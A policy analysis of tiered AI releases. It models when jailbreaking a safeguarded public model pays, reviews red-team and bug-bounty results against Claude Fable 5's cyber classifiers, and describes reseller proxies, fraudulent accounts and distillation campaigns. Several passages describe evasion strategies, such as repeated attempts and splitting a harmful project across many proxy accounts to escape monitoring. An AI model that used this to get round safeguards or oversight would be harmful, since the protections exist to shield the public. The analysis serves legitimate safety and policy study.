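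Businesses make the same choice for their customers. GPT-5-Nano, the cheapest model in the GPT-5 family, accounted for 85% of the growth in OpenAI's token volume on Vercel's gateway in July. In the same month, Google's share of the tokens used by personal assistants fell by more than half, while DeepSeek's more than tripled. Vercel says changing models takes one line of code, and the assistants' users may never learn of the change.

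None of these figures measures accuracy, so they can't show how many more wrong answers a free user gets about medicine, law or the news. A model's overall benchmark score is a poor substitute for that measurement. Tunguz's 77%, for example, doesn't mean that a cheaper model gives wrong answers roughly a quarter of the time. It might match the best model on common questions and fail badly on rare ones.

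A fair test of reliability would put the same questions to the free and paid versions of one product on the same day. It would use the apps people use, because usage limits and automatic switching between models affect the answers as much as the underlying model does. For health questions, it should also separate harmless errors from those that might lead someone to delay treatment. Price is likely to matter most for users who can neither check an answer themselves nor pay a professional to check it.

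## The incentive to break the public tier's safeguards

When a model refuses a request, some users switch to another model and others try to break the safeguards. Users have more reason to try to break Claude Fable 5's safeguards than those of earlier public models, because it has the abilities of the restricted Claude Mythos 5 behind its classifiers. At launch, Anthropic wrote that criminals who could profit from cyberattacks would be motivated to get round its safeguards.

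### When a jailbreak is worth attempting

An attacker who considers a jailbreak already has other tools. Call the value of the best substitute V₂ and the value of the unlocked top model V₁. An attempt succeeds with probability p, and it costs c whether it succeeds or not. After a failure the attacker can still use the substitute, so trying is worth pV₁ + (1 − p)V₂ − c on average, while not trying is worth V₂. Trying is the better choice when:

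**p(V₁ − V₂) > c**

Here p is the chance that a whole series of prompts succeeds, and c includes the attacker's time, computing, and an allowance for the risk of a ban or arrest.

In an invented example, an extortionist expects to make $400,000 with the unlocked model and $200,000 with the best open-weight one. Breaking the safeguards would take $5,000 of work and has a 10% chance of success. It also carries a 5% chance of an arrest, which the extortionist counts as a $200,000 loss, so the risk adds $10,000 to the cost. The attempt brings in an extra $20,000 on average and costs $15,000, so it pays. It stops paying as open-weight models improve:

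| Value of the substitute (V₂) | Expected gain, p(V₁ − V₂) | Gain after costs |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $30,000 | $15,000 |
| $200,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| $250,000 | $15,000 | $0 |
| $300,000 | $10,000 | −$5,000 |

But closed models also improve. If a new release would be worth $500,000 once unlocked, the expected gain is again $20,000, even for someone who has the $300,000 substitute. The incentive shrinks only when open-weight models improve faster than closed ones.

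The gap between V₁ and V₂ depends heavily on the task. Anthropic compared Mythos 5 without safeguards with Claude Opus 4.8, Fable's fallback model. Mythos 5 turned known Firefox crashes into a working exploit in 88.4% of attempts, and Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8%. But on CyberGym, which tests the ability to reproduce known flaws, Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1%. An attacker therefore has a lot to gain from unlocking Fable if they need new exploits, but very little if they only need to reproduce known flaws.

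Open-weight substitutes are also easy to misuse. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) report that the leading open-weight model gave a violating answer to 44% of 1,849 cyber misuse prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%.

Even a low success rate per attempt can add up over many attempts. According to the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a firm that tests AI safeguards, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons in November 2026 had a 1.4% chance of breaking the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 51% chance of at least one success after 50 attempts against Astra or 12 against Gemini. Real attempts aren't independent, since a safeguard that stops one version of a prompt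 will often stop the next. One success may also yield only one forbidden answer. Still, repeated attempts improve the odds, which is why developers watch for them and close accounts.

A developer can weaken the incentive by changing any term it controls. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce. A narrow jailbreak has a low V₁ because it unlocks little, and an expensive one has a high c. Monitoring raises c further because it makes Anthropic more likely to notice a successful attack and shut it down.

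### The safety margin

Anthropic keeps most jailbreaks of Fable narrow by blocking more than it thinks is dangerous. It sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, which Anthropic published in July together with examples:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, penetration testing, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block |
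| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, responding to an intrusion | Allow |

A perfect classifier would block only the first two categories. Real classifiers misjudge some requests, so Anthropic sets them to allow only requests that look very clearly safe. As a result, they also block many requests that are probably harmless, a group Anthropic calls the safety margin.

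The margin also limits what small bypasses can achieve. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a minor jailbreak as one that reaches the margin but not the dangerous behaviour beyond it. For example, a user might get Fable to find a flaw that other public models would also have found. V₁ in the incentive condition is then barely higher than V₂, and the effort is wasted. More serious jailbreaks cross the margin and unlock one specific harmful behaviour or, if they are universal, a whole class of them.

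These safeguards also flag some harmless requests from ordinary users, and Anthropic expected Fable's unusually wide safety margin to frustrate them. Mowshowitz defends the tradeoff in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, arguing that the public was never going to get Mythos, so Fable should be compared with using Opus 4.8 for everything. By that standard, users are better off with Fable even if the safeguards send them back to Opus 5% of the time.

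That is a good argument for releasing Fable with its safeguards, but it doesn't show how wide the margin had to be. Anthropic has since narrowed it. Fable 5.1, the next version, kept the same blocks on risky requests but allowed some searching for vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic, and Fable 5.2 then cut blocks by more than half. Better classifiers may explain some of the change, since more accurate ones need less margin.

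A wide margin may also lead legitimate users to attempt jailbreaks. A freelance security worker whose legitimate request Fable keeps blocking also gains from bypassing the safeguards, and may feel entitled to do so. If such users start experimenting, Anthropic's monitors will have to distinguish more innocent attempts from malicious ones.

### How Fable 5's safeguards held up

Anthropic screens Fable's traffic for cyber misuse in two steps. A probe monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes suspicious conversations to a classifier, and the two together determine whether to block. On ExploitBench, a test of building exploits, this system flagged 407 of 410 runs, but took 27 turns on average. Those runs didn't include attempts to evade the safeguards, so Anthropic also had people attack them.

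The largest test was the bug bounty that Gray Swan ran with Anthropic, in which over 1,000 hours of work produced no universal jailbreak. Nearly all the attempts came in a public competition that targeted Opus 4.8, with safeguards very similar to those of Fable 5. That competition had received about 100,000 attempts by 5 June, and Anthropic estimated the hours from that number. Participants found two jailbreaks, each of which worked on only one of the simpler tasks. Fable 5 received 2,000 submissions in a private competition, and none succeeded.

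Unlike a real attacker, participants couldn't automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic's automated attacker could rewind, and it got Fable to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks. With their usual safeguards, Opus 4.8 completed 57% and Opus 4.7 completed 73%. The tasks were mostly simple, and Anthropic doesn't consider Fable's 5% a significant weakness.

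The UK's AISI got further, finding a jailbreak within a few hours that got Fable to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get Fable to carry out several malicious steps in a row, but they couldn't reliably get it to finish a long task. AISI called these results interim. It also warned against treating the time taken as a measure of the safeguards' strength, because the testers had to adapt their methods to a new kind of task.

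Less skilled attackers would probably have had a harder time. When another outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, Fable complied with none of the harmful single requests. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, needed five days to adapt an earlier method to get Opus 4.8, running behind Fable's safeguards, to exploit a Firefox flaw. It also found separate jailbreaks for several simpler tasks, but those didn't work on other tasks.

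Anthropic expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. That is not much work for a well-funded group. But Anthropic can update its classifiers when it learns of a jailbreak, and the attacker then has to do the work again.

FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, has tried to put a price on the work. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its researchers ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models and calculated what an attacker using their tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak. They defined this as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as cybersecurity:

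| Model | Cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably over $14,000 |

These figures are the costs of finding jailbreaks with one set of tools, not market prices. FAR.AI tested common techniques and assumed a low-effort attacker. For some models, expert refinement produced about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. By 3 August, five days after the leaderboard appeared, a universal jailbreak had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Gleave runs FAR.AI.

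The leaderboard is also relevant to V₂, because an attacker who can unlock Grok for $58 has a substitute for Fable besides open-weight models. Weak safeguards at one company therefore reduce the incentive to attack a better-protected model, but only because they give attackers an easier target.

Safeguards have improved, though not steadily. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that the time AISI needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months, and that it broke every system it tested. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, describes how quickly the advantage can shift between attackers and defenders. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that a new defence had withstood 1,700 hours of attack without a universal jailbreak. The following month, AISI published a much stronger attack method,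 and in April it needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5.

### The Amazon report

Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch. They used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Their report prompted the export controls that led to the June suspension.

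Anthropic thought the bypass was minor. It gave the same work to other models and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weakest. If this is right, V₁ − V₂ was close to zero, and an attacker had no reason to use Fable. Anthropic concluded that the researchers had reached only the safety margin.

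The comparison is good evidence of what Amazon's researchers obtained, but weaker evidence of what someone else could have obtained with the same method. Strong and weak models will both find the easy flaws in a program, so they differ only on harder targets. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but its published comparison covers only the flaws in the report.

The government evidently took the bypass more seriously. According to CNAS, officials had heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. The administration described its source as a "highly credible trusted partner". CNAS writes that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the flaw and disable access. Anthropic replied that the government's letter contained no details of the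 concern, and that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

Anthropic assessed the harm in the results it had seen, whereas officials with a report of a bypass three days after launch may reasonably have worried about what would come next. There is no public account of the government's technical reasoning, so it is hard to tell whether officials had evidence of something worse. Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI later tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That makes a general failure unlikely but does not rule out a serious vulnerability.

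Before restoring access, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't measure resistance to other techniques. Anthropic believed the reported bypass gave attackers nothing new, but the classifier that blocks it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained that the first version was too restrictive.

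### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way of measuring the bypass they disagreed about. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It rates a jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker models.
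- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can't lower the result, but they can raise it if the formula seems to understate the danger, for instance when a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

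Capability gain counts for more than the other criteria, because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is automatically CJS-0. Capability gain closely resembles V₁ − V₂, and it also falls as substitutes improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in a common piece of software. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell at that time would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

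If Anthropic's account of the Amazon bypass is right, the bypass would presumably have scored zero or close to it on the scale. The government might still have disputed the capability gain, so the scale wouldn't have settled the argument by itself. But both sides would have known to test whether the method could get Fable to do something that other available models couldn't.

CNAS proposes different criteria for jailbreaks: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the results are, how many people could reproduce it, and its depth, meaning whether it works only for a single answer or also through a long autonomous task. Anthropic's draft doesn't score depth separately. Doing so would have been useful for AISI's results on Fable, where getting single answers took hours and completing long tasks remained out of reach.

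Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the draft scale but object that developers grade jailbreaks of their own models, often by rules that outsiders can't see. A company that advertises its model's resistance to attack has a reason to rate a successful attack as minor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to receive reports, grade them and coordinate fixes, while CNAS would give a similar role to CAISI and the National Security Agency.

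The idea has since spread beyond Anthropic's partners. Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has proposed its own rating system. The system is modelled on CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of software flaws, and rates jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. It could give developers a common vocabulary, but because it comes from their own association, it doesn't answer the objection about companies grading themselves.

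### Whether tiering leads to more attempts

If the incentive condition holds, people should try harder to break a public model when its safeguards block more capabilities. Testing this prediction would require counting jailbreak attempts before and after a tiered release and adjusting for the number of users. Attempts from Anthropic's bounty can't be used for this because the company invited them, and FAR.AI measured the cost of a jailbreak rather than how many people look for one. The prediction therefore rests on reasoning and a few incidents.

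Those incidents are mixed evidence. The Russian-speaking hacker who wanted an unreleased Claude model clearly valued the capability gap, but tried to break into computer systems rather than jailbreak a public model. Z.ai turned to easier targets when Fable's safeguards spoiled the answers it was collecting. The condition predicts this behavior when c is high and a good substitute is available.

Any effect of tiering on this incentive also depends on what tiering is compared with. If Anthropic had released Fable with the same safeguards and offered Mythos to nobody, a jailbreak would have been worth just as much to an attacker. The incentive comes from giving the public access to a strong model, and the restricted tier adds little except publicity about what the model can do. The restricted tier may even reduce attempts, because approved security teams no longer need a jailbreak. If Anthropic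 had limited the model to approved users, as it did with Mythos Preview, the public would have had no model of that strength to jailbreak, and attackers would have had to target approved accounts.

The number of attempts may matter less than how widely a successful jailbreak spreads. The first person to find one does all the work, but anyone who gets a copy can use it with almost no effort until the developer fixes the vulnerability. A single hobbyist who publishes a universal jailbreak could therefore do more damage than many criminals who each try and fail to find one.

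Developers can influence what people do with the jailbreaks they find. When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5, it opened a reporting programme for the model, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave praise its terms. Anyone can submit a cyber jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement. They can also tell other affected developers, and publish the finding once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. But the programme pays nothing, and Anthropic has warned that unless reporting jailbreaks pays well, a malicious researcher may have an incentive to sell one on the black market.

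## Resold access and false identities

People who can't get a model from its developer, for example because of a national ban, or who don't want to pay full price, can buy access through a reseller proxy. This is a server that passes their requests to the model through accounts that aren't their own. Programmers in China, where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude, call it a transfer station. Reseller proxies weaken every safeguard that relies on knowing who is using a model.

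### The market for resold Claude

*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes a trade that operates openly on shopping sites, messaging apps and the code-sharing site GitHub. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, relied on public discussions, desk research and informal conversations. Her study sets out who does what in the trade but doesn't estimate its size. Three groups take part:

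- **Account suppliers** open or acquire accounts in bulk, with help from people who sell phone numbers and foreign payment cards.
- **Reseller proxies** spread customers' requests over a pool of these accounts, replace the ones that Anthropic closes, and take payment through Chinese apps.
- **Customers** include individual programmers, companies, app makers and smaller resellers who repackage the access.

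Few people run more than one or two parts of this chain. If Anthropic shuts down a proxy, the proxy's suppliers and customers remain, and someone else can soon reconnect them.

Resellers usually charge one yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens, a discount of about 85%. Qian puts the normal range of discounts at 70–90%, and Okta, a company that sells login software, reports the same range on underground forums and messaging services. One English-language seller accidentally exposed its user count of about 880. Okta thinks there are more Chinese-language sellers and that they are much larger.

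Resold Claude is cheap in China because resellers pay so little for it. A ban alone should have made it more expensive, as bans do with most smuggled goods.

### Where the margin comes from

Promotional credits are the best-documented source of cheap access. One seller that Okta investigated said on its website that it pooled accounts with free cloud credits and charged 5–15% of the official price per token. Amazon was offering new cloud customers $100 in credits at the time. Another seller attributed its prices to credits meant for startups, but Okta tested the service and didn't find the trace it expected from that source.

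Resellers of shared subscriptions exploit the difference between two official prices. A heavy user can get far more usage from a flat monthly plan than by spending the same money on tokens. In an invented example, a $200 plan covers usage that would cost $2,000 by the token. A reseller who divides it among several customers at a quarter of the official token price takes in $500 and keeps $300 after paying for the plan. Qian bases her account of this practice on what developers say publicly, and she doesn't measure how common it is.

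Some resold access is stolen. Qian reports that accounts opened with stolen cards also enter the pools, but she couldn't establish what share they make up. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) documents the theft of existing accounts. One software architect received a $25,000 bill for use he hadn't authorised, and another organisation's bill reached nearly $1 million. Kirk's team at Okta also examined leaked data from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. It contained thousands of valid session tokens, which keep a user logged in, for AI and other technology companies. These findings show that criminals steal and sell access, but not how much of it reaches Chinese resellers.

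Several Chinese developers claim that resellers profit mainly from selling customers' logs and offer cheap tokens to attract customers, but Qian could not verify this. A reseller can read every prompt and answer, and records of real programming work could help another company train a model. Collections of Claude's reasoning circulate online without a clear source, but they could have come from anyone with an account.

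Qian thinks prices at 5% or 10% of the official rate make sense only if resellers sell logs. Okta's findings weaken that argument, because the seller with free credits charged about as little and attributed its prices to the credits alone.

### What buyers receive

Resellers can also save money by delivering less than they advertise. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 resellers whose services appeared in the code behind 187 academic papers. In late 2025 they tested 24 of these services in depth, covering eight models from each of three popular resellers.

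Researchers used a method called fingerprinting, which compares a service's answers to a fixed set of questions with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 services tested (46%) matched a different model from the one advertised. In a trial on the team's own services, the method wrongly flagged 3% of the honest ones. At that rate, testing 24 honest services would produce fewer than one false alarm on average.

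Three of the mismatches show how the pricing varied:

| Model advertised | Closest match | Price compared with official |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model | Same |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model | 9% higher |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model | About 7 times as high |

The two resold versions of GPT-5 whose fingerprints matched GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test. A model as small as GLM-4-9B should not score that high. The substitute may have been a different model from the one the fingerprint matched, or the resellers may have sent different requests to different models.

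The audit's most striking result came from MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams, on which the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% and the resold versions averaged about 37%. One question was about what a poorly equipped hospital should do when a patient in labour with major bleeding requests a transfer. The official service answered correctly all three times, while all three resellers gave the same wrong answer every time.

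The 37% figure comes from the three resellers that the researchers tested in depth, all of which passed the fingerprint check for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Qian nevertheless cites it as evidence of model swapping and writes that the researchers audited all 17 resellers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers used the real model but saved money by cutting back the reasoning it does before answering, which a buyer who checked only the model's identity would have missed.

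A newer audit, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. These resellers had English websites and took credit cards or PayPal, so they may differ from the ones Qian describes. The team asked each model 25 questions, five times each, and compared its accuracy with the official version's. They flagged a difference for at least one model at seven of the ten cheap resellers and at two of the ten that charged the official price or more.

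That contrast could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and accuracy. Wu and colleagues can't tell which model any service used. Their test could also miss a careful substitution. In simulations where the cheaper GPT-6 Luna answered a quarter of the questions meant for Astra, the test detected this only 4% of the time.

Five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. The extra tokens could be hidden instructions that the reseller added or false accounting. At one reseller, Wu and colleagues confirmed from the account balance that the customer paid for the extra tokens. These charges can cancel out a discount. If a reseller charges 80% less per token but adds 4,200 tokens to a 1,000-token question, the customer pays as much as 1,040 tokens would cost at the official price.

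Resale therefore narrows the capability gap by less than the advertisements suggest. It may also help misusers less than they expect. When Zhang and colleagues tried one jailbreak on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the official version's answers scored 0.90 for harmfulness, while those from the resold versions scored about 0.67. The researchers couldn't explain the difference, and in other tests the resold versions scored higher.

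### How resale weakens safeguards

A model's classifiers still apply to requests sent through a reseller's proxy. Claude Fable 5's filters check each request regardless of who sends it, so a buyer who asks for an exploit should get the same fallback as everyone else. But resale undermines vetting, bans and long-term monitoring, which all depend on each account belonging to one person.

The developer sees the proxy's network address and the account holder's details, neither of which identifies the person who wrote the prompt. If the account is stolen, the records point to the account's rightful owner. Kirk warns that this makes attacks carried out with stolen AI access much harder for investigators to trace.

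Bans do little damage to a proxy with many spare accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Qian writes that a banned operator can set up a replacement within hours. The virus researchers' platform that Anthropic banned in May was back within days.

A proxy also spreads one person's requests across many accounts. Suppose someone divides a dangerous project into 40 innocent-looking questions. If they send all 40 from one account, the questions appear together in its history. If a proxy assigns each question at random to one of 20,000 accounts, the chance that any account receives two or more is about 4%. Anthropic's 30-day retention of Fable traffic would preserve all 40 questions, but the account records would not link them.

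Real proxies may scatter requests less than this, because resellers have some reason to avoid the added expense of moving a long conversation between accounts. Developers can also search for patterns across accounts. Anthropic noticed that accounts used by DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times, and it traced some of the accounts to particular researchers.

But that campaign involved more than 150,000 exchanges, and 40 questions would leave a much fainter pattern. Qian argues that a terrorist seeking help with a biological weapon could plausibly use the same methods as a programmer avoiding a national ban, though she doesn't report a case of this.

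### Criminal demand for premium accounts

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported in May 2026 that state-backed hackers and criminals were seeking anonymous access to premium models through pooled accounts and automated sign-ups. These methods help them avoid usage limits and bans, and they use free trials to cover some of their costs.

Google links two of its examples to China. One hacking group tried to use software that opens premium accounts automatically and cancels them straight away. Another, which has targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia, used tools that combine accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Google doesn't say how many hackers do this, or what the pooled accounts let them do that a single account would not.

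In Google's report, "premium" means a paid plan, which anyone with a valid card can buy. The hackers were trying to use the public tier anonymously and in greater volume. Google says they had not found a way to break the core security of the best models, so anonymity and volume may have been the easiest things for them to get.

Okta reported that an AI video company offering free trials received more than 105,000 fraudulent, automated sign-up attempts from just 251 network addresses. Okta's two accounts give different periods for these attempts, one month and three years, and neither includes the number that succeeded. One seller also defrauded buyers by charging $40 for an account with the same company and falsely promising that it would become a paid membership after the trial.

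### What identity checks can do

An identity check, also called know-your-customer or KYC, requires users to prove who they are before they get access. Anthropic had long asked new customers for a phone number and a payment card with a matching address. In September 2025 it also barred companies operating anywhere in the world if they are more than half owned by firms in unsupported countries. In April 2026 it began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie.

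Qian doubts that this check will stop resellers, who can use convincing forgeries or pay real people to pass it. She points to Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that registers people by scanning their eyes. Brokers collected scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya and sold them for under $30 each. This shows that a market in borrowed identities can exist, though a selfie matched to an official document may cost more than an eye scan.

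Identity checks would make some resellers' schemes unprofitable even if resellers could buy identities cheaply. A reseller who spent $30 on an identity to collect the $5 of free credit that Anthropic gives new accounts would lose money. But if a $30 identity opens an account that serves ten customers for a month, it adds only $3 to each customer's costs. If Anthropic closed such accounts after a day, the reseller would need a new identity every day, and the added cost would rise to about $90 per customer per month. Identity checks therefore work best alongside fast detection.

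An identity check can also miss people because it applies only to some users. Qian notes that she reached Claude from mainland China without being asked for identification. The check also establishes who opened an account, but someone else may be using it. A verified customer can share the login, and a thief with a stolen session token can skip the login page.

Kirk recommends that businesses cap how much each access key can spend and restrict each key to known network addresses, as OpenAI already requires for GPT-6-Cyber. Okta also favours passkeys, which tie a login to a physical device and are hard to copy or share. It has not seen passkeys in any of the fraudulent sign-up campaigns it tracks. Okta sells these products and concedes that passkeys won't stop a determined person from opening an account.

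Stricter checks may also harm people who never use AI. Someone paid to let a reseller use images of their face can't control what happens to those images afterwards. Qian warns that criminals could reuse them to open bank accounts or create deepfakes, leaving the person pictured to deal with the legal consequences.

### Distillation through fraudulent accounts

AI companies are among the resellers' customers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for distillation:

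| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Programming, use of tools and computers |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming, use of tools |

That averages roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could produce without attracting attention. Anthropic found the campaigns by looking at many accounts together and seeing the same kinds of prompt repeated across them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

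The network with more than 20,000 accounts mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Qian criticises Anthropic and the White House for treating proxies as a tool that a few AI companies designed to extract American models, when those companies are customers in a much larger market. Anthropic's account is closer to hers than her criticism suggests, since it also describes the proxies as commercial services with other customers.

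The US government made its own accusations in a White House memo in April and expanded them in September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The three agencies accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as the companies Anthropic had named. They wrote that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024, partly through transfer stations, and that distillation was the core of their development strategy.

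According to the agencies, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, a claim that bears directly on the gap between closed and open-weight models. Because of the June suspension, Fable had been available for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July. Moonshot could have collected a lot of data in that time through a large pool of accounts, but could only have used it late in training.

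The agencies advise AI companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that an ordinary customer wrongly suspected of it would get worse answers without knowing. Anthropic had removed a similar secret limit on Fable in June because researchers made the same objection.

Chinese officials reject the accusations. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, called the September advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The embassy had also denied earlier accusations, and TechRadar quotes its statement that Beijing attaches "great importance" to protecting intellectual property. None of the six companies answered requests for comment. The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, which The Next Web distinguishes from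 directing them.

Chinese regulators were more conciliatory in private. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, reports that US officials raised the matter at a meeting in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing systems.

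### How much distillation narrows the gap

A US official told Reuters that the US government believes large-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security, a US law and policy journal, takes a middle position, arguing that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone".

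Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. The documents show that distillation is common in Chinese industry, and some describe how it works. In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model. A developer pays for each answer once and can then reuse such examples indefinitely.

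None of this measures how much of the gap distillation closed. The number of exchanges is a poor guide, because a few thousand well-chosen answers can improve a model more than millions of routine ones. A proper test would be to train the same model with and without the answers from American models and compare the results. The Chinese developers could run that test on their own models, but they have little reason to publish it. The people making the strongest claims also have interests at stake. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls on AI chips, citing distillation as a reason to keep them.

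Distillation may also leave a developer dependent on its rivals. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House official behind the April memo, doubted that the abilities of distilled models would hold up as detection improved. The Shanghai researchers also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work. So far, though, open-weight models have kept pace. UK AISI found the lag in hacking broadly unchanged between July and November, after months in which American companies were trying to block distillation.

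### Whether tiers cause resale

Most resale has little to do with restricted tiers. The services that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2025 sold public models and were operating before Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. The sellers that Okta examined in 2026 offered Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and an OpenAI programming model, all publicly available in supported countries. Customers bought from them to get around a national ban, pay less or avoid leaving a record of their identity, and those reasons would still apply if Anthropic and OpenAI abolished their restricted tiers.

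National bans and high prices also need different remedies. Cheaper official access would take customers from resellers in countries where Claude is legal, but it wouldn't help a programmer in China. Opening the Chinese market would remove the need for a proxy there, though some customers would still use resellers for the discount. Neither change would affect someone who wants Mythos because Fable refuses to write an exploit.

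Claims from June 2026 that people had resold restricted access to Mythos remain unconfirmed. Unauthorised use is better documented. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported in April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day Anthropic announced the limited release, and had used the model regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents and one anonymous source. It described no sale, and access can leak through or around an approved organisation without a reseller.

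An advertisement for Mythos would be weak evidence that anyone had sold it, because resellers often deliver something else. Fingerprinting might not show which model was sold either, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ only in their safeguards. A reseller could pass off one as the other on most tasks, and a buyer would notice the difference only on requests that Fable's classifiers block.

Approved accounts would also be harder to resell in the usual way. A proxy survives bans by replacing its accounts cheaply, but Anthropic and OpenAI approve organisations individually and know who they are. A reseller who lost an approved account would struggle to get another, and would probably charge far more than the official price to cover that risk. A mass market in Mythos is therefore unlikely, though a reseller could still make a single expensive sale to a buyer who needs the model only once.

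Developers' vetting programmes are still a target. In February, Anthropic listed security research programmes, along with educational and startup accounts, among the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts, and said it had tightened verification for all three. Someone who falsely passes as a security researcher could gain access to a model with fewer safeguards, rather than just the discount that a false student identity provides.

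## Risk among vetted users and developers' own staff

Developers can vet approved users more thoroughly than the public, but each approved user can do more damage. A restricted tier gives the most dangerous abilities to a few hundred organisations whose staff work with fewer filters. Any of these organisations becomes a danger if an employee misuses the model, carelessly exposes access to it or has that access stolen.

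### The chance of at least one breach

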